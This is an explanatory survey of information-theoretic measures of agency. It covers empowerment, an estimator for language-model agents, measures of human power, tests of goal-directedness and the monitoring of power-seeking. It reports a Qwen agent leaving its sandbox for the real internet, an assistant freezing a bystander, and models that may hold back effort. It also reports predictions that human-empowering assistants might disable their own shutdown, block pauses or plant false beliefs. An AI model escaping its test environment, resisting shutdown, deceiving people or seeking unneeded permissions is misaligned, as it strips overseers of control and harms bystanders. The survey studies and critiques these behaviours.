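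This works only for small systems, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially: five actions over ten steps give almost ten million. For continuous movements, researchers often treat the channel as linear with normally distributed noise. If the agent's movements have variance P and the noise has variance N, the capacity in one dimension is ½ log₂(1 + P/N). A robot arm that typically moves 10 cm, with an error of 1 cm, has a capacity of 3.3 bits. If somebody keeps bumping into it and the error rises to 5 cm, the capacity falls to 1.2 bits. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* extends the approximation to noise that varies from place to place and finds the same effect in simulations, where agents that maximize their own empowerment keep away from others whose movements they can't predict. This prevents collisions without an explicit rule.

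### Estimating empowerment from what language models do

Neither method suits a language model browsing the web, whose actions and observations are both text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, ICML 2026) introduces EELMA, an estimator for such agents. It measures effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour, without maximising over possible behaviours.

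On the open grid, a robot that chooses each of its three actions at random has 4.25 bits of effective empowerment. This is less than the capacity of 4.64 bits because the robot ends up near its starting cell more often than far away. A robot that always walks east has zero. A highly skilled agent that pursues a single goal and always takes the best action also has zero, because the current state already determines its action. Effective empowerment can therefore indicate skill only if the agent pursues many different goals. Song and colleagues gave their agents many tasks and hid the tasks from the estimator.

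EELMA compares each action with a later state, chosen at random so that nearer ones are more likely, and estimates

effective empowerment = average of log₂ [p(later state | state, action) / p(later state | state)].

At a fork where the agent goes left or right equally often, and each path leads to a different place, this is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

Counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work well with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would be counted as different states. EELMA instead turns each text into a short list of numbers and trains neural networks to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also includes observations from other runs. The networks do this once given only the agent's current observation, and again given the action as well. With ideal training, a candidate's score is the logarithm of how much likelier it is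 given those inputs than in general. Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it gives the logarithm of the ratio in the formula.

The subtraction also leaves an error, which disappears only with perfect training and an unlimited number of candidates. Each version of the game gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Some of EELMA's estimates are negative, although true mutual information cannot be.

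Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two tasks where they could calculate empowerment by counting. GPT-4o-mini moved around a grid of 25 cells with boxes in the way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with four disks and 81 possible positions. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates for individual states and the counted values was 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, the typical error of counting rose to 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

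In the same two games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. They also calculated the capacity, the most empowerment the agents could have achieved, with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Adding boxes or disks made effective empowerment fall further below this capacity.

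### Results on the web and with tools

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of practice websites. The table covers the three OpenAI models. The fourth model was Qwen2.5-32B, which has downloadable weights.

| Website | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed / bits | GPT-4o: tasks completed / bits | o3: tasks completed / bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11% / 0.42 | 14% / 0.51 | 12% / 0.38 |
| Reddit | 5% / 0.42 | 14% / 0.71 | 17% / 0.39 |
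| Shopping | 16% / 0.50 | 13% / 0.69 | 15% / 0.55 |
| Shop administration | 9% / 0.36 | 15% / 0.46 | 17% / 0.36 |

Song and colleagues compared the estimates with a reward that is lower when a task takes more steps. On GitLab, Reddit and shop administration, the rank correlation ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, but on the shopping site they found no clear relationship. They suspect that agents failed there because they couldn't reason about prices, not because they couldn't navigate the site.

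These correlations look less impressive beside the plain success rates. GPT-4o has the highest effective empowerment on all four sites, but among these three models it completed the most tasks only on GitLab, and it completed the fewest on the shopping site. Across all 16 pairs of model and website, the correlation between effective empowerment and reward is 0.39. None of the simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16, but with 16 points a correlation of 0.39 could easily be chance.

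Qwen's results on Reddit show that effective empowerment can overstate how well an agent performs. In about 40% of its runs, the model left the practice site for the real internet and visited many pages unrelated to its task. This raised its effective empowerment to about the level of GPT-4o-mini and o3, although it performed poorly. This sensitivity may be a strength in a safety monitor, which should detect when an agent leaves the test environment.

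On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, Qwen2.5 models of three sizes succeeded 28–34% of the time, and their effective empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On the retail tasks, they succeeded only 3–7% of the time, and effective empowerment fell with size. The smaller models invented many invalid commands and received a different error message for each, which counted as influence. Effective empowerment and success have a correlation of 0.71 over all six results, but since the trends with model size are opposite in the two sets of tasks, most of that correlation must come from the difference between airline and retail tasks.

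EELMA also identified logging in as an important step, though no reward had marked it. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop-administration site and left the password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. EELMA scored typing valid login details at 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones at −0.09 bits. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username is useless without the password.

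All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they failed most of the web tasks. Current agents finish far longer tasks, so the relationship between effective empowerment and success needs testing again. It may well change when most attempts succeed, because agents that have learned the best way to do a task tend to vary their actions less.

### From attaining goals to having influence

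Empowerment leaves out whether anyone wants the outcomes that an agent can choose among. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that includes this. For each goal g that a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. They call this probability, reduced if success takes longer, the capability C(g). A person's power is then

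individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all the candidate goals.

The exponent ζ is above 1 in their version, and they suggest 2, so that two goals the person is certain to attain count for more than four goals with a 50% chance each. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, but not knowledge of which goal the person has.

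Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures. The link is goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. In November 2026 they proved that

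floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to path ≤ empowerment.

The proof of the first inequality uses an imagined observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever goal the path satisfied. If people usually attain their goals, the observer is usually right, so the path must contain information about the goal. The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over policies, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those policies.

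With N equally likely goals, no two of which the same path can satisfy, the floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^(individual power) / N.

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the floor is zero.

In the eight-room building, each room gives one possible goal, which is for the robot to end its trip there. Every command works nine times in ten, so every capability is 0.9. The proof also allows ζ = 1, which gives an individual power of log₂ 7.2 = 2.85 bits. This is more than the dispatcher's empowerment of 2.25 bits, so the bottom of the chain has to be the floor rather than individual power itself. With e = 0.1, the floor is 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits, and all four quantities in the chain are equal. With ζ = 2, individual power is 2.70 bits and the floor drops to 1.77 bits.

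### Influence over things nobody cares about

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment with an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps to act. An assistant can give the person control of either a board of seven switches that affect nothing else or a set of controls that lead to the goals.

| What the person controls | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
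|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The goal controls | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip any one of seven or none at each of the three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible paths. With the goal controls there are only 13, because the person can go to one of four goals at any of the three steps or never go. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the useless switches, and adding more switches would widen the gap without limit.

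A better outcome space would fix this example. If we count only which goal, if any, the person has reached at the end, the switches are worth zero bits and the goal controls are worth log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. But choosing that outcome space requires knowing roughly what people care about, and much of empowerment's appeal is that it doesn't require this.

### When every goal produces the wrong result

Coarse-graining can't fix the other failure. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and nine times in ten a machine delivers the drink they select, but otherwise it breaks down. An observer of the path learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted. Now suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that each button produces the other drink. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, and empowerment is unchanged. But if the person keeps pressing the button marked with the drink they want,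 they never get it. The capabilities fall from 0.9 to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

A real customer would probably notice and start pressing the other button. Capability would then recover, because it depends on how the person behaves. If the interface is complicated or changes often, people may never adapt. An AI assistant that maximizes only goal revelation has no reason to prefer the correct wiring.

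Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation was 0.50 and the floor was 0.27. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 58% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did so 42% of the time. Random picks would agree 2% of the time, so the measures are related. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal and no controls had been swapped, so neither failure could occur.

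Capabilities are hard to measure in a deployed system because they concern goals that people might not have. For monitoring, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on goal revelation that needs only two averages from usage logs. Suppose there are ten possible goals, users attain the one they pursue 80% of the time, and a typical session satisfies two of the ten. A session would then satisfy a randomly chosen goal 20% of the time. The bound is the KL divergence between these two success rates:

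0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

The bound is positive whenever the two rates differ, including when users do worse than chance, so a monitor has to check the success rate too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise this number, because rewarding a system for its score on a measurement makes that measurement unreliable.

### Assistants that try to empower people

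An assistant that increases a person's empowerment could be useful without knowing what the person wants. It might open doors and clear obstacles, and otherwise leave the person free to choose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea to Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, who in 2017 proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Since then, several groups have built assistants that use approximations of empowerment.

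One problem is that people often want to go where they have few options. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing its own empowerment won't seek a goal that offers little of it. The same applies to an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment. If the person wants to rest in a small room at the end of a corridor, the assistant may keep steering them back to the lobby, where they have more empowerment.

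Heitzig and Potham want assistants to increase their capability-based measure instead. Because an assistant usually affects many people, they combine individual powers I into a total,

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

where ξ sets how strongly the total favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a total of 2 bits, but if one has 1 bit and the other 5, the total is only 0.9. The assistant also considers future power and avoids risks to it. Heitzig and Potham recommend that it favour better actions without always taking the one that scores highest, in case its model of the world is wrong.

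In simple models, they prove that such an assistant limits the number of options it offers and asks for confirmation. It limits the options because people make mistakes when choosing from a long menu. If a person's choices have a precision of β, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or 19 options for β = 3 and ζ = 2. An assistant maximizing ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. In an example where people give the wrong command one time in ten, the new assistant asks for confirmation once before carrying out the order.

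Other predictions are more worrying. For most settings of one model, the assistant lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It may also prevent a pause if people depend on it heavily. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them cooperate, and that it might gain more power than the people it helps.

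*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists similar effects. Both papers suggest that these may not be undesirable, since they occur only when total human power increases. This defence is weak because the assistant acts on its own estimate of human power, and people most need to be able to shut it down when that estimate is wrong. Both papers call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

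### Harm to bystanders

Helping one person can reduce what others can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using a 25-cell grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to raise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a random one would have, for 100 random layouts per row.

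| What the assistant could do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rates near 50% don't show much by themselves, because an assistant that ignored the bystander might raise the bystander's empowerment in some layouts and lower it in others. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues think that assistants inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance and stopped them by freezing the bystander. Assistants raising the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to interfere.

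The choice of baseline also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user. This counted as a loss for the bystander because the baseline was an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it would have counted as no change. In other cases the assistant actively harmed the bystander under either baseline, for example by moving onto the bystander's goal and staying there.

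To fix this, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new training improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. An assistant with several bystanders would also need to know what each could do, and someone would have to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

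### What a high or low value shows

If the model is right, a capacity of zero means that nothing the agent can do within the time allowed makes any difference to the outcomes we are counting. But a robot behind a door that takes four steps to open has zero empowerment over three steps, and it may get out soon afterwards. The calculation also has to cover every action available to the agent, including any that its designers didn't intend.

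Low effective empowerment is much weaker evidence. The agent may lack influence, but it may also be idle, committed to one course of action or deliberately holding back. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do should give it many different goals and good reasons to pursue them. Even then, the result shows only what the agent did under those conditions, but its capacity may be higher.

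A high capacity means that the agent's situation offers many distinguishable futures. The agent may not know how to reach them, as with the password, and they may differ only in ways that nobody cares about. High effective empowerment, if estimated accurately, means that the agent does know how to reach many distinguishable futures, because its own actions produced them. The differences between them may still be ones that nobody cares about, as with the smaller Qwen models' many error messages.

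Two empowerment values are comparable only if they are calculated for the same actions, number of steps and outcome space, and if both are capacities or both are effective empowerment. The same conditions apply when we divide empowerment by energy, as Takahashi and Hayashi do. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small difference in bits can be a large difference in options. In a deterministic world, an agent with 12 bits of empowerment can choose among four times as many outcomes as one with 10.

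Empowerment doesn't measure whether an agent has a goal. The robot on the open floor has 4.6 bits of empowerment whether it is looking for a charger, wandering at random or waiting for a command. To tell these cases apart, we have to see which of its options it takes, and whether it still ends up in the same place when somebody moves the walls.

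## Testing whether a system is strongly goal-directed

Moving the walls is the last step in testing whether a system is strongly goal-directed. A system is strongly goal-directed if it keeps bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change, and if its pursuit of that outcome is the best explanation of what it does. Narrowing the possible futures by many bits isn't enough to show this, since a valley also narrows the possible futures of every ball that rolls into it.

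### A test in five steps

1. Choose which outcomes to distinguish, and how finely, before looking at any results.
2. Estimate the passive baseline by switching the system off or leaving it out, and work out how well the best blind policy would do.
3. Vary the starting conditions at random, so that no fixed routine or timetable can succeed by luck.
4. Use one of the information bounds to calculate the least information about the starting conditions that the system must be using.
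5. Block the system's usual route and see whether it reaches the same outcome another way.

The table applies these steps to a ball, a thermostat and a software agent.

| System | Result | Best blind policy | Least information in use | With the usual route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball released at one of eight points in a valley | Always stops at the bottom | Does equally well | 0 bits | The ball stops at the obstacle |
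| Thermostat in cold or mild weather | The room is always at 20 °C | Removes no entropy | 1 bit | The room goes cold |
| Software agent looking for a report in one of 16 folders | Delivers it 99% of the time | Delivers it one time in 16 | 3.5 bits | The agent delivers it another way |

The ball removes 3 bits of entropy, but the shape of the valley accounts for all of them, so we can't infer that the ball has observed anything or has a goal. If someone puts a brick on the slope, the ball stops behind it. Water is a harder case because it passes the fifth step. If we dam a stream, the water rises until it spills over or flows down another way. But we still can't credit the water with a goal under the fourth step, because the land again accounts for all the narrowing.

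For the thermostat, suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild. With the heater off, the room settles at 12 °C in cold weather and 20 °C in mild weather. With it on, the room settles at 20 °C or 28 °C. Leaving the heater on or off gives two possible temperatures, so no blind policy removes any entropy. The thermostat brings the room to 20 °C in either weather, which removes 1 bit, so it must be using 1 bit of information. If we open a window, it runs the heater for longer and the room stays warm. If we unplug the heater, the thermostat's switch stays on but the room cools. The thermostat holds the temperature steady against any disturbance that its one switch can counteract, so it is goal-directed in a very narrow way.

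The software agent has to put a report on a server, and the experimenter hides the report in one of 16 folders, varying the folder between runs. The 3.5-bit figure comes from the goal-based theorem and assumes that the agent succeeds 99% of the time from every folder. To be fairly confident of that success rate, we would need about 300 runs without a failure for each folder, or 4,800 in all. Suppose we then disable the copy command, and the agent opens the report and writes its contents to the server instead. We would expect this if the agent's goal is to get the report onto the server, but not if it is only following the routine "find the folder and run the copy command". The evidence for the goal is stronger if the agent is unlikely to have practised the workaround, because a routine learned in training could include it as a fallback.

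How we block the route matters. If we forbid the copy command instead of breaking it, an agent that stops to ask for permission may be pursuing the outcome just as strongly while respecting a rule. Its failure to deliver the report wouldn't show that its goal is weak.

### From information to a world model

The agent's 3.5 bits are information about where the report is, not about how the computer works. A program that looks up the right command for each of the 16 folders would have all 4 bits of that information, but nobody could use its table to predict what an unlisted command would do. A world model, in the sense relevant to planning, predicts the result of each action in each state.

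Roger Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is famous for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the actual result is much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this assignment of actions to states as a model, but the policy may assign the same action to every state. If the robot is perfectly reliable, a dispatcher who always sends "room 3" minimizes the entropy of its final location, even though this policy contains no information about the building.

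Richens and colleagues' own theorem requires competence at many goals instead of low entropy. It covers environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, whose laws stay the same and whose state the agent can see in full. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach room 3, then room 5", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, a deterministic agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Then anyone who can question the agent can work out the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

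√(2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the command "clockwise" moves a robot to the next room with an unknown probability p, and otherwise the robot stays put. The agent must first switch on a red or a green light, then try the command 100 times from room 1. Red wins if the command works at most k times, and green wins if it works more often. The agent can't change the odds, so it can only pick the better bet. We repeat the test with different values of k and find where the agent's choice changes from green to red. If it changes near k = 70, p is about 0.7.

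For p = 0.7, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. Deeper goals make the bound tighter. The bound can still be too loose for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small relative to a probability of 0.7 but ten times a probability of 0.001.

An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a world model. Its choices may show which command is more likely to put the robot in room 3 on the next move, but not how likely either command is to do so. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no useful bound on these probabilities. The thermostat is such an agent, because it responds only to the present temperature.

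They also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals of each depth tested. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n as agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that act partly at random. For the random agents, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between red and green wins half the time. That is always at least half as often as the best bettor, so the agent meets the standard for δ = 1/2 without knowing anything. With δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, Cifuentes's bound for p = 0.7 is 0.074, so a competent agent can't hide much by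 randomizing.

These theorems are a better foundation than the good regulator theorem, but they are awkward to use as a test. To check that an agent comes within a tenth of the best possible performance, we must already know how the environment behaves. The theorems also show only that the environment's probabilities can be inferred from the agent's choices, which, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to plan. The software agent succeeded at only one task, however many folders it started from, and the theorems require success across a far wider range of goals.

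### Rare-valid lift and internal simulation

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, offers a more direct route from outcomes to an internal model. He measures how much a system raises the probability of futures that are rare under the passive baseline but valid, meaning that they satisfy some standard such as physical possibility or correct code. If V is a set of such futures, its rare-valid lift is

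lift = [P(V) − P₀(V)] / P₀(V),

where P₀ is the baseline and P the distribution with the system at work. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 gives a lift of 499. Adding one and taking the base-2 logarithm converts this to 9.0 bits. For a system that always succeeds, the result in bits is the optimization power of reaching V, so the measure is less new than it looks.

His theorem concerns the system's simulation of the world. Fidelity, Φ, is the share of V that the simulation identifies as possible targets, weighted by baseline probability. The theorem assumes that the system multiplies the probability of any valid future it has identified by at most α, and that it doesn't raise the probability of any valid future it has missed. The new probability of V is then at most

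αΦ·P₀(V) + (1 − Φ)·P₀(V),

and so

lift ≤ (α − 1)Φ.

With α = 500, a lift of 400 requires a fidelity of at least 0.8. Chattopadhyay concludes that high lift is impossible without accurate self-simulation.

Most of this conclusion follows from the second assumption. If missed futures can't become more likely, all the lift must come from the identified ones. Without that assumption, a system could multiply the probability of missed futures by α as well, and the limit would be α − 1 at any fidelity, even zero. A robot with one built-in routine that always ends in room 3 does this, raising the probability of a chosen outcome without simulating anything.

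Even with both assumptions, high lift doesn't require high fidelity unless α is small, because knowing one reliable way to succeed is often enough. Suppose there are a thousand valid futures, each with a baseline probability of one in a million, and the system knows how to bring about just one of them. Its fidelity is 0.001. If it always brings about that future, the probability of V rises from 0.001 to 1, for a lift of 999, the highest possible. This is consistent with the theorem because α is a million. Fidelity also compares the simulation's targets with V as represented in the simulation, so fidelity can be perfect even when the simulation is wrong about the world.

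Chattopadhyay estimates the lift of an expert human's writing at 5 × 10¹⁴ and that of GPT-5's at about 6 × 10¹³. The human figure is a rough count of interpretable English sentences, 5 × 10²¹, divided by a rough count of excellent ones, 10 million, and it assumes that the expert always writes an excellent one. The GPT-5 figure is an eighth of this because GPT-5's prose has slightly lower entropy, 0.74 bits per character against 0.77 for published books, which over 100 characters is a factor of 2³. Neither figure is based on ratings of actual sentences. A recording that repeated one excellent sentence would get the expert's score, so the score doesn't distinguish writing ability from repetition. Lift is still a reasonable way to report the second step of the test if we can estimate the baseline.

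### Is a goal the better explanation?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and mostly takes the actions that best achieve it. The method gives the two explanations equal prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to see which better predicts the system's behaviour.

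A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, even when it doesn't look ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room at 20 °C" are about equally short.

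Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four balloons. They compared two explanations of its path, one treating the triangle as a device that could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, and the other treating it as an agent whose goal could be any of the balloons. The table gives −ln of the probability that each explanation assigned to the path, so a lower figure means a better fit.

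| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy path gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, probably because it is longer and hard to explain as a simple reaction. The random path shows a weakness in the method, which has to pick one of the two explanations even when neither fits.

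The answer also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.5, an agent that could change its goal scored 30.3, and an agent that couldn't scored 92.1. The path is therefore overwhelming evidence for an agent if the observer considers agents that can change goals, and for a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative.

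MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's actions, without a rival explanation. For each level of success at the goal, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the average advantage of the best of these policies over a random guess:

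MEG = average of [ln q(action | state) − ln(1 / number of actions)], summed over decisions,

where q is the policy that predicts best.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction therefore gives that move a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. MEG here equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement. But if the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left still scores 1 bit, although its movement contains no information about the cheese's position, so MEG can't replace the fourth step of the test.

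MEG doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, and it is zero if the system can't affect the goal. It gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always finds it, because both are equally unlikely to be accidents. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so the same system can score higher on a longer task. Easy goals produce low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a grid world from one square to four, the best policy's score fell because more policies would have succeeded.

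### Tests on language models

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing each model with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, Everitt and colleagues gave each model three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and asked it to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm. To estimate what full effort would achieve, they asked each model in a separate test only to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it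 would have built with estimates that good. If random towers average 15 cm, full effort would give 18 cm and the model's actual towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and all of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

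The method is still current, though these models are long out of date. Its main weakness is that it infers ability from effort on a smaller task, so a model that holds back on both tasks looks less able and gets too high a score. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model trained to be brief may skip measurements in pursuit of brevity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues come closer to the five-step test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a full map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its moves got worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias toward one direction.

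They then put a locked door across the route, with a key elsewhere on the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third layout, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs in the layout without a door, so an evaluator who recorded only success there would have missed its tendency to pick up useless keys.

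They also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about its move, the probe identified about 75% of squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these matches must be luck, since any wrong move has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate map.

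A second probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after reasoning and 42% before. Before reasoning, it also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The model's activity therefore contains traces of a plan. But the model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered that activity one layer at a time at the positions the probes had read, so the probes don't show that the model acts on this information.

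### Watching for growing influence

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known power-seeking theorems in 2021. The theorems show that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most goals are easier to achieve from positions that keep more options open. Suppose a robot must choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to seven, with no way back. If each of the eight rooms is equally likely to be its goal, the second door is the best choice seven times in eight. Choosing that door gives the robot an empowerment of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, compared with zero for the first door.

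Critics reply that training doesn't draw goals at random and rarely produces optimal policies. Turner himself later warned against applying the theorems to trained systems. The count also depends on the coarse-graining. If we divide the single room into seven corners and treat each as a possible goal, the two doors become equally attractive. The theorems are therefore a poor basis for predicting that a particular AI system will seek power, but they are a good reason to monitor empowerment. For example, if an agent assigned to deliver one report gains write access to every server, its operators should find out why.

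An evaluator could adapt Arghal and colleagues' two-route layout for this purpose by offering an agent two equally good ways to do a job, one of which also provides a permission the job doesn't require. The evaluator would also need a control in which neither route provides the permission, because the agent may prefer that route for some other reason.

Even a clear preference for the permission wouldn't show that the agent values power for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system's MEG is at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. An agent that needs a permission to finish its job will therefore look as if it wants the permission.

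### Errors to expect

A low score may mean that we measured the wrong thing. If a video recommender steers its users towards more predictable tastes, but the evaluator records only how long they watch, the system may look almost aimless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

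The opposite mistake is to read a goal into the behaviour, as when we see a sequence of coin flips and suppose that exact sequence was the goal. MEG has the same problem if we apply it to a system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score for some utility function. A language model's MEG for the text it writes is therefore uninformative. We can guard against this mistake by naming the goal in advance and testing it on runs that weren't used to choose it.

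It is easy to mistake a large effect for evidence of a strong goal. A power cut leaves every lamp in a city dark, whichever ones were on before, and so removes far more entropy than most agents ever will. The blind term lets us catch this mistake, provided that we include the power cut among the possible blind actions.

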